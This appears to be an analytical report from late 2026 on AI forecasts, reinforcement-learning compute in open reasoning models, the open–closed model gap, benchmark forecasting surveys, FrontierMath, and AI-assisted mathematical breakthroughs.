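| Date | What Anthropic's prediction would require |
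|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers 1.3 times as fast |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times; two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times; tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI almost fully automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI almost fully automates AI research |
| March 2027 | powerful AI |

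Greenblatt thought this path needed the length of tasks that AI can complete to double in less than a month, but he expected it to double about every five and a half months. He also argued that automating engineering would not be enough. Engineers working ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, since experiments would still need compute, and the last few skills that models lacked could take a long time to train. He forecast that December 2026 would look like the March 2026 row of the table.

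Actual progress fell between the two forecasts. Greenblatt estimated that Mythos Preview was making Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive in April 2026, close to the 1.75-fold engineering speed-up he had not expected until the end of the year. The measures differ slightly because his forecast covered only engineering, but he had been too cautious by perhaps half a year. Anthropic's path required a near-tripling by June, which looked far off given his April estimate.

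The models of December 2026 partly fit Anthropic's description. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. In those fields, the Nobel comparison no longer seems far-fetched. The 30 hours of work on one goal also fit the description of tasks lasting hours or days, though not yet weeks.

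Fable 5.2 falls short of the description's interfaces because it accepts text and images but not audio or video. Gemini 4 Argon does accept audio and video. It is unknown whether Anthropic could run millions of copies of Fable 5.2. The model averaged 44 minutes per Artificial Analysis task, which is a reason to doubt that it always works at ten times human speed.

Its largest shortfall is probably in replacing workers. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about the context a new employee would get. According to Mantell and Stewart, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed best, but neither reliably met the organisation's standards. The models were strongest at coding and data analysis and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, which are central to automating research. Fable 5.2 was released too late for that test. Mowshowitz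 (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes the business-school professor Ethan Mollick calling the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI," meaning superb at some things and weak at others.

Anthropic's strong prediction has therefore not come true so far. For it to come true, AI would have to automate research engineering almost completely now and the rest of AI research by about February. Greenblatt's deadline is seven months away, and Fable 5.2 makes success more likely than it seemed in the summer. The government submission's weaker wording, that something "could" happen "as soon as" a certain date, would not be proved wrong if it happened later. The submission's firmer claim, about the current administration, cannot be judged until 2029 unless powerful AI arrives first.

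## Open reasoning models from DeepSeek-R1 onward

OpenAI and xAI disclosed at most how much RL compute had grown from one closed model to the next. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish more, including GPU-hours, training steps and scores from intermediate stages. Researchers can also rerun RL on these models and change one thing at a time. The best measurements of how RL compute affects performance therefore come from open models, though the models used in controlled experiments are far smaller than commercial ones.

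### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, five weeks after the full o1. It had first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason through RL alone, but whose answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore went back to the pretrained model, V3-Base, and alternated RL with fine-tuning on written examples.

The first round of fine-tuning used a few thousand solutions, many of them cleaned-up versions of R1-Zero's work. RL on reasoning tasks followed. DeepSeek then had the improved model write about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of general work such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection. It finished with 1,700 more steps of RL on a mixture of reasoning tasks and ordinary requests. The scores after each stage come from *DeepSeek-R1*:

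| Stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| Second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| Final RL | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

The first round of RL added 15 points on AIME, and the last added less than 2. DeepSeek says this is because the model had already done most of its reasoning training by then. Chat performance improved most in the final round, when DeepSeek began to reward helpful answers to ordinary requests.

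R1-Zero's gains shrank in a similar way during training. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

R1 improved on V3 much less in software engineering than in mathematics. It scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, up from V3's 42.0%, while its AIME score was double V3's 39.2%. DeepSeek had done little RL on software tasks because each attempt took too long to evaluate.

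### What R1 cost

Epoch AI's estimate for R1's RL stage, 6 × 10²³ FLOP or about $1 million, corresponds to some 2 trillion generated tokens. Epoch AI used the figure as a baseline when forecasting how soon growth in RL compute would slow. DeepSeek later published much lower numbers:

| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
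| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1-Zero and R1 took 142,000 GPU hours. Epoch AI estimated that a similar Nvidia run, which took 140,000 hours on comparable H100 chips, used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the same conversion, DeepSeek's RL used roughly a quarter of the compute originally estimated. That would be about 5% of pretraining compute rather than 20%, if Khatri and colleagues are right that R1-Zero alone used 3.75%.

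R1 scored 6.6 ECI points above V3 after less than $300,000 of extra training. DeepSeek's total leaves out pretraining and earlier trial runs on a smaller model, but the result strengthens Amodei's point that RL was still cheap in January 2025.

### Reasoning learned from other models

Like Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored well with little RL relative to pretraining. Its RL stage used less than 1% of the pretraining compute. Before RL, both models were trained on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. Nvidia used outputs from R1, and Microsoft used outputs from OpenAI's o3-mini.

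Nvidia's RL run took almost as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's. It was a small share of total training compute mainly because Nvidia started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was pretrained with more than ten times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.

Phi is the clearer example of a model that did well with very little RL. Epoch AI reconstructed its RL run as 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight answers per problem. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the run used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for this 14-billion-parameter model, several thousand times less than DeepSeek used.

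R1 also benefited from imitation. Training it took 41,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero, yet it did slightly better on AIME, probably in part because it began with R1-Zero's cleaned-up solutions. Counting only R1's own RL would therefore understate the compute needed to produce its reasoning.

### Larger RL budgets after R1

Other open developers gained about as much as DeepSeek from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese company Moonshot gained 5.5 ECI points from Kimi K2 to Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 146.11 in November 2025. The thinking version of Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen3-235B model scored 5.7 points higher than the ordinary version released the same month. The initial conversion to a reasoning model thus seems to add about six points, including the benefit of longer answers but not any gains from further RL.

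DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) that its post-training budget was equivalent to more than 10% of the pretraining cost. It argued that other open developers were limiting their models by spending too little on post-training.

DeepSeek used much of V3.2's RL to train models it did not release. It trained specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, and used their answers to train a single general model. That model was only slightly weaker than the specialists, and a further round of RL eliminated the difference. To avoid running out of tasks, DeepSeek also generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts for training agents.

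V3.2 scored 146.47 on the ECI, 6.8 points above R1. If DeepSeek used exactly 10% as much compute for V3.2's RL as for pretraining, and pretraining compute was similar to R1's, then V3.2's RL used about twice as much compute as R1's. The gain would then be more than 20 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, several times the most that o3 could have gained from its tenfold increase. Either DeepSeek used well over 10%, or most of the gain came from better methods, better tasks and further pretraining.

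DeepSeek also described V3.2 as comparable to GPT-5, but it was 3.5 points behind on the ECI. A variant called Speciale, which DeepSeek trained only on reasoning and allowed to use longer reasoning, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 mathematics and informatics olympiads. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched Gemini 3 Pro in reasoning. Some of the best results depended on extra inference compute, as with the closed models.

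DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.24 in April 2026, and an August version scored 155.18. Such a fast gain under the same name suggests more post-training rather than a new pretrained model, but the scores alone cannot confirm that.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, reached 157.33 in July. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the company's next release, reports that Moonshot attributed K3's improvement mainly to its architecture. By that account, RL does not explain the whole gain.

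That next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a better test of RL because Moonshot kept K3's base and changed mainly the post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company said it used substantially more RL compute across hundreds of kinds of task, and reworked its methods so that extra compute gave stable returns. K3.1 Pro raised the best open score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index from 46 to 55.

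This is the same kind of experiment as Grok 4, with a better result. "Substantially more" compute could mean twice as much or twenty times as much, and the amount can't be determined from the model's published parameters, so the return per tenfold increase is unknown.

### Controlled experiments on RL compute

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest open study of the question, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a public set of 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each test problem 16 times, and its score was the average share of correct answers.

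In the study, the researchers first varied one part of a basic recipe at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reverted each part in turn to its original version, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they tried larger runs, including one of 100,000 GPU-hours.

They fitted the same S-curve to each run, and its halfway point C_mid, steepness B and ceiling A show how different changes affect learning:

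| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed learning at first but raised the performance that training could eventually reach, so a developer who compared only short runs would have rejected both. The larger model helped most, surpassing the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) also identifies model size as the most influential factor the study scaled up.

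Among the algorithmic choices, the formula for updating the model and the precision of the arithmetic affected the ceiling most. Other choices mainly changed how quickly a run approached it. For example, having some GPUs continue generating answers while others updated the model reduced idle time but only slightly affected the ceiling.

The distinction became less clear once the researchers combined the good choices. Undoing any one of them changed the ceiling by no more than about two points, roughly the variation between identical runs. Higher precision, which had helped a lot in the basic recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under ScaleRL. One improvement can evidently make up for the lack of another, so their separate gains can't simply be added.

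The predictions held up well. In the 16,000-hour runs, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half. For the 100,000-hour run, a fit to the first half gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and a fit to the whole run gave 65.5%.

When the researchers instead fitted a power law, the usual curve for pretraining, to nearly the same first half of the data, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the predicted ceiling to 74%, still well above the true level.

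### Shrinking gains near the ceiling

The values for the run with larger batches show how sharply returns can fall. The researchers used the same batch setting for their 100,000-hour run. The table assumes the model starts at 24.5%, so its total possible gain is 40 points.

| GPU-hours | Share of total gain | Score | Points from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 56% | 46.8% | – |
| 25,000 | 80% | 56.6% | 9.8 |
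| 50,000 | 93% | 61.7% | 5.1 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.6% | 1.9 |
| 200,000 | 99% | 64.2% | 0.6 |

Increasing RL compute from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds about 21 points, but the next tenfold increase, to a million, adds less than one. An accurate estimate of the return on compute in one part of a run can therefore be badly wrong for the next.

The ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, so it does not imply that frontier models were about to stop improving. A developer that enlarges the model, allows longer answers or finds harder problems moves to a new curve with a higher ceiling. Models can therefore improve steadily across releases even if every individual run levels off, but that progress then depends on these other changes as well as on more compute.

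Shen and colleagues' later chess-puzzle experiments support this view, since models with more pretraining data gained more from RL. Cheng and colleagues' results support it less clearly, because only their run on mathematics and code began to level off. Khatri and colleagues found S-curves for both subjects, with a more gradual rise for code. Run length may explain the difference. Cheng's runs lasted 350 steps and Khatri's longest lasted 7,400, so Cheng's mathematics run may have ended before it began to level off.

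The experiments also measure progress narrowly, because Khatri's test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In some runs with small batches, scores on those test problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. A laboratory curve can therefore predict scores on its own test problems accurately and still overstate how much users would gain.

### The prediction that an open model would pass o1

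The annual State of AI Report predicted in 2024 that an open-source alternative to o1 would surpass it "across a range of reasoning benchmarks." In its scorecard, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), this counts as a hit because R1 beat o1 on three benchmarks, the first three in this table:

| Benchmark | o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
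| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 is better described as roughly equal to o1 in mathematics than as having "surpassed" it. R1 beat o1 by less than a point on three benchmarks and trailed it by four to 17 points on the other three. DeepSeek took o1's scores from published reports because it could not easily use the model from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed. On the ECI, R1 was 3 points behind o1, and their 90% intervals do not overlap.

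The prediction still came true within the year, and there is stronger evidence for this than the scorecard includes. Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B thinking model scored 144.77 in July 2025, two points above o1. By then, OpenAI had already released o3, which scored 147.06.

### The gap to closed models

R1 encouraged people to expect that open models would soon catch up with closed ones. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek itself wrote that the gap between them "appears to be widening." Epoch AI's scores support that assessment. The last column below shows how many days each open model was released after the first closed model that scored at least as high.

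| Open model | Release | ECI | Best closed score by then | Gap in points | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.72 | 142.67 (o1) | 3.0 | 34 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.11 | 150.29 (GPT-5 Pro) | 4.2 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.47 | 153.06 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 6.6 | 229 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.24 | 161.71 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 12.5 | 260 |
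| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.33 | 162.48 (Claude Fable 5) | 5.2 | 133 |

The gap widened after R1 and then narrowed with K3. The V4-Pro row makes the low point look somewhat worse than it was, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had scored 151.00 four days earlier. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points.

Other measures show the gap changing differently over time. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, also found the smallest gap around R1's release. It put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train toward public tests, so the private figure is probably the better guide to ability on new problems. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used Artificial Analysis' index and found instead that the gap had peaked at almost ten months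 with DeepSeek-V3, just before R1, and later narrowed to 2–3.5 months.

Raschka (2026) made the most recent estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by comparing each open model with the first publicly available closed model to match it on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

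Raschka's lags at release do not show a steady trend toward zero. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. The lag also depends heavily on the measure. Raschka counts R1's 130 days from the release of o1-preview and o1-mini, but both score below R1 on the ECI, which gives a lag of 34 days.

Open models came closest to the frontier with Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, but only briefly. The model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot offered it through its own service in October. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and five days later Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 65.

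Forecasts of a quick convergence were therefore too optimistic. In July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that K3 could narrow the gap with the US within "weeks." On Raschka's measure, the lag at release fell by only a month between K3 and K3.1 Pro, which took Moonshot more than three months to deliver. The State of AI Report's narrower 2025 prediction, that a Chinese lab would overtake the US labs on a major leaderboard, was more accurate. K3 took first place on Arena's web-development board in July 2026, though the reviewers noted that it led on one task rather than overall.

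The newsletter Interconnects described open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. This description fits the record better than either convergence or a steadily growing gap. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also suggested that closed labs could gain an advantage by applying RL directly to feedback from their users. Developers whose models run mostly on other people's computers would find this approach harder to copy.

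Distillation makes the narrowing gap between open and closed models difficult to interpret. If an open developer trains on a closed model's answers, part of its progress comes from the closed developer's RL, so its own RL compute looks more productive than it was. This can happen unintentionally. DeepSeek said it had not intentionally trained V3-Base on synthetic data, but acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

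The accusations grew in autumn 2026, when US security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all took public steps against distillation by Chinese labs. Moonshot denied that K3's improvement came from copying existing models. 佘 argued that K3.1 Pro was a counterexample, because Moonshot had improved its model after American labs strengthened their defences. This is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress on its own, but it does not rule out copying, since the defences may not have blocked all distillation, or Moonshot could have collected answers earlier. Outsiders would need to know what data and how much compute K3.1 Pro used to tell how much of the gain came from Moonshot's own RL.

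## Forecasts of benchmark scores and mathematics

Most of the developers' predictions included neither a benchmark nor a probability, so they are hard to grade. Outside forecasters were more specific. In a survey around the turn of 2025, several hundred people predicted the best score on each of five benchmarks a year later, and their median predictions were mostly close. Progress in mathematics was harder to predict. In 2026, AI systems began to settle famous open problems, and no forecast of a benchmark score had indicated that they would.

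### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, so some people answered before the news and others after it. The organisers promoted the survey on Twitter, by mailing list and through their own networks, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). After filtering, they had 421 respondents, who could skip any question.

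Epoch AI reviewed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The respondents were fairly junior. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, above 10%. These views are common among people who work on AI safety but not in the wider public, so the survey shows what a group that expects faster progress and more danger than most people predicted.

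| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

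On METR's RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, so a model that beats that solution scores above 1.

Scores on the other four benchmarks rose by an average of 40 points, compared with a forecast of 33, so a group that expected faster progress than almost anyone else still slightly underestimated it. About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of those ranges did on each of the five benchmarks, with an average of 81%, so as a group they judged their own uncertainty well. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

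Two of the results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score is for Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. A July update changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and about a tenth of the benchmark's tasks depend on live web pages, so a December score does not measure quite the same thing as the score respondents started from.

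### Why the forecasts missed on SWE-bench and Cybench

Respondents said they expected a very high score on SWE-bench Verified because coding suits reasoning models, developers compete on this benchmark in particular, and scores often climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI agreed with all of these arguments and was slightly puzzled that the forecasts were too high. It doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because other analyses found that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems in its own tests.

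The starting score may explain some of the error. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but AI Digest did not count that figure because it came from giving the model five attempts at each problem and keeping the best. The highest eligible score in December was 62%. A respondent who started from 71.7% and expected a gain of 16 points would have forecast 88%, which was the median. The actual gain, measured from 62%, was 19 points. On this reading, respondents judged the pace of improvement about right but started from too high a score. *AI 2027* also predicted too high a score on this benchmark.

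AI Digest gave respondents a starting score for Cybench that was too low. It told them the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured o1 at 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

Epoch AI found two other causes in written explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some had judged the tasks to be hard and had not extrapolated from earlier scores. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. Anthropic did publish a high score for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that the company had set up (the 82% in the table).

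### The effect of o3 and the miss on revenue

Forecasts made after the o3 announcement were generally higher and more accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard had answered before the announcement. They made up a third of the leaderboard but held only seven of the top 40 places.

The survey's largest miss was on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Here too the starting figure was out of date. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct base.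 Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, fewer than for any benchmark.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue, which she forecast at about $17 billion. Unlike the median respondent, she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, and she noted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated nearly all of them except FrontierMath. Her errors run counter to the usual complaint that scores rise quickly while usefulness lags behind. But revenue is a rough measure of usefulness, because it also depends on prices, marketing and how many people have heard of the product.

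The remaining forecasts had mixed results. Respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They correctly expected OpenAI to raise its risk ratings for hacking and for models acting autonomously. They gave a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high," but the organisers judged that this had happened. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give much help to people without expert training.

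### FrontierMath

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, but it was an average of two groups that were both wrong.

FrontierMath consists of several hundred unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. Each has a definite answer, such as a number or a matrix, that a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Epoch AI added a fourth tier of research-level problems in the summer of 2025.

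When Epoch AI released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of it. Epoch AI had shown some of the hardest problems to leading mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Terence Tao, who thought the problems would resist AI for at least several years. Six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%.

That score did not refute Tao, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and o3 could have reached 24% without solving any of the kind he had seen. The figure also came from OpenAI's own testing, and the best score that Epoch AI later measured for o3 was 18.7%. The announcement still raised people's expectations a great deal. The median forecast in the survey was near 11% before it, about 30 points below the eventual result, and near 50% afterwards, about 10 points too high. Combining the two groups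 produced the accurate-looking 40%.

Some forecasters considered much higher scores. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved as no. In Epoch AI's survey review, the writer said he had expected well over 50% and considered 75% a reasonable forecast, because he thought models would soon solve most of the graduate-level problems. He attributed his mistake to reading too much into o3's jump and into the difficulty tiers, since a model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.

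Errors in the benchmark were another reason, though nobody knew it at the time. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, fixed or removed 42% of the problems. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would therefore have scored between 58% and 67% on the original benchmark.

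Errors in the benchmark almost certainly put a score of 85% out of reach in 2025, however good the models were. The Metaculus page listed an error rate of "probably 10%" among its considerations, but the true rate was about four times that. Although the survey's forecasters predicted the score correctly, the errors meant that it understated the model's ability. If the faulty problems were unsolvable, a model that scored 40.7% solved some 60% to 70% of the sound ones.

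### Saturation of the hardest tier

Progress on Tier 4 was much faster in 2026.

| Model | Release | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best before GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% |

The first two scores come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the third from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and the last from OpenAI. Three months before Astra came out, Epoch AI fixed 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which explains part of the jump to 98%. If those 19 problems had been unsolvable, GPT-5.4 Pro would already have been solving about 60% of the other 31 in March. A rise from 60% to 98% in six months is still very fast, and it ended the benchmark's usefulness less than two years after Tao's comment.

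OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had gained an unfair advantage by learning the answers, they should have done better on the 28. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the withheld problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. There is no such breakdown for Astra.

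GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint. Searching the literature well is a real research skill, but the problem was meant to test a different one.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) go back further and were too low. In early 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at about 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, put it at 16% or more. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament later that year, AI experts put the chance at 8.6% and superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, put it at 2.3%.

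These forecasts all came before reasoning models. By July 2024, a Google DeepMind system had come within a point of gold, though people had to translate the problems into formal language and the system took up to three days on some of them. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google each reached gold, solving five of the six problems and scoring 35 of 42 points. Both worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

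No AI solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI had about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's contest. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems got a perfect 42 in July. The Olympiad had gone from an unlikely target to a saturated benchmark in four years, with most of the change in the last two.

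### Research results in 2026

Olympiad and FrontierMath problems have known answers. In 2026 AI systems also produced answers that nobody had.

| Date | Result | System |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | OpenAI model |
| 19 July | the Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions | Claude Fable 5 |
| 8 September | the equations of fluid flow can break down | internal OpenAI system |
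| 6 October | results on hundreds of open problems | internal OpenAI model |
| 20 November | the Riemann hypothesis is true | Claude |

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's model showed that it can grow faster than that. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question in algebra.

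The September result settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million award. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can and includes a version written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

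The circumstances of that proof make it harder to use as a measure of AI ability. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it a "massive result" but "not without controversy." OpenAI launched its agents after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and the agents found the proof in about 88 hours. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had by then worked on related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough in August.

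According to Buckmaster's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster then asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the drafts that the two had put into Codex. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. The proof holds either way, but it is less clear how much the system's result depended on other people's ideas or on the knowledge that a solution was within reach.

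Ten weeks later, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge said that he guided the approach at first and that Claude outpaced him near the end, so this too was joint work.

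### Who expected this

Hardly anyone had put a date on results of this kind. Epoch AI came closest in an early-2025 essay, which gave a 3 in 5 chance that an AI would surpass the best human mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. That forecast has a year left, and it now looks much more likely than when Epoch AI made it. Amodei thought "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 and would be able to prove unsolved theorems, and he was right about that ability.

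Experts disagreed widely even about the distant future. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 81%, and a tenth of the experts answered 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and he was right that a solution was close, but a competitor found it.

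Even in January 2026, Cotra thought it only about 20% likely that by December an AI could write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In August she judged that AI had beaten this forecast "in spirit." She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, and several people told her that AI systems still could not explain their work well enough to write the paper alone.

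### Why benchmark forecasts could not show it

Even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would not have shown whether a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis. The benchmark checks only the final answer, which a model can sometimes reach by informed guessing, whereas a proof needs a complete argument. The people who wrote the problems also already know the solutions, so a model could score 100% and still be unable to solve problems that no one has solved.

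Averages also hide rare successes. Suppose a model can solve 1% of open problems. On a benchmark of 100 such problems, it would probably score about 1%, and a forecaster might dismiss it. Given 4,000 problems, the same model would produce about 40 new results, and the few most famous would make the news. For its October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them (9%), according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*.

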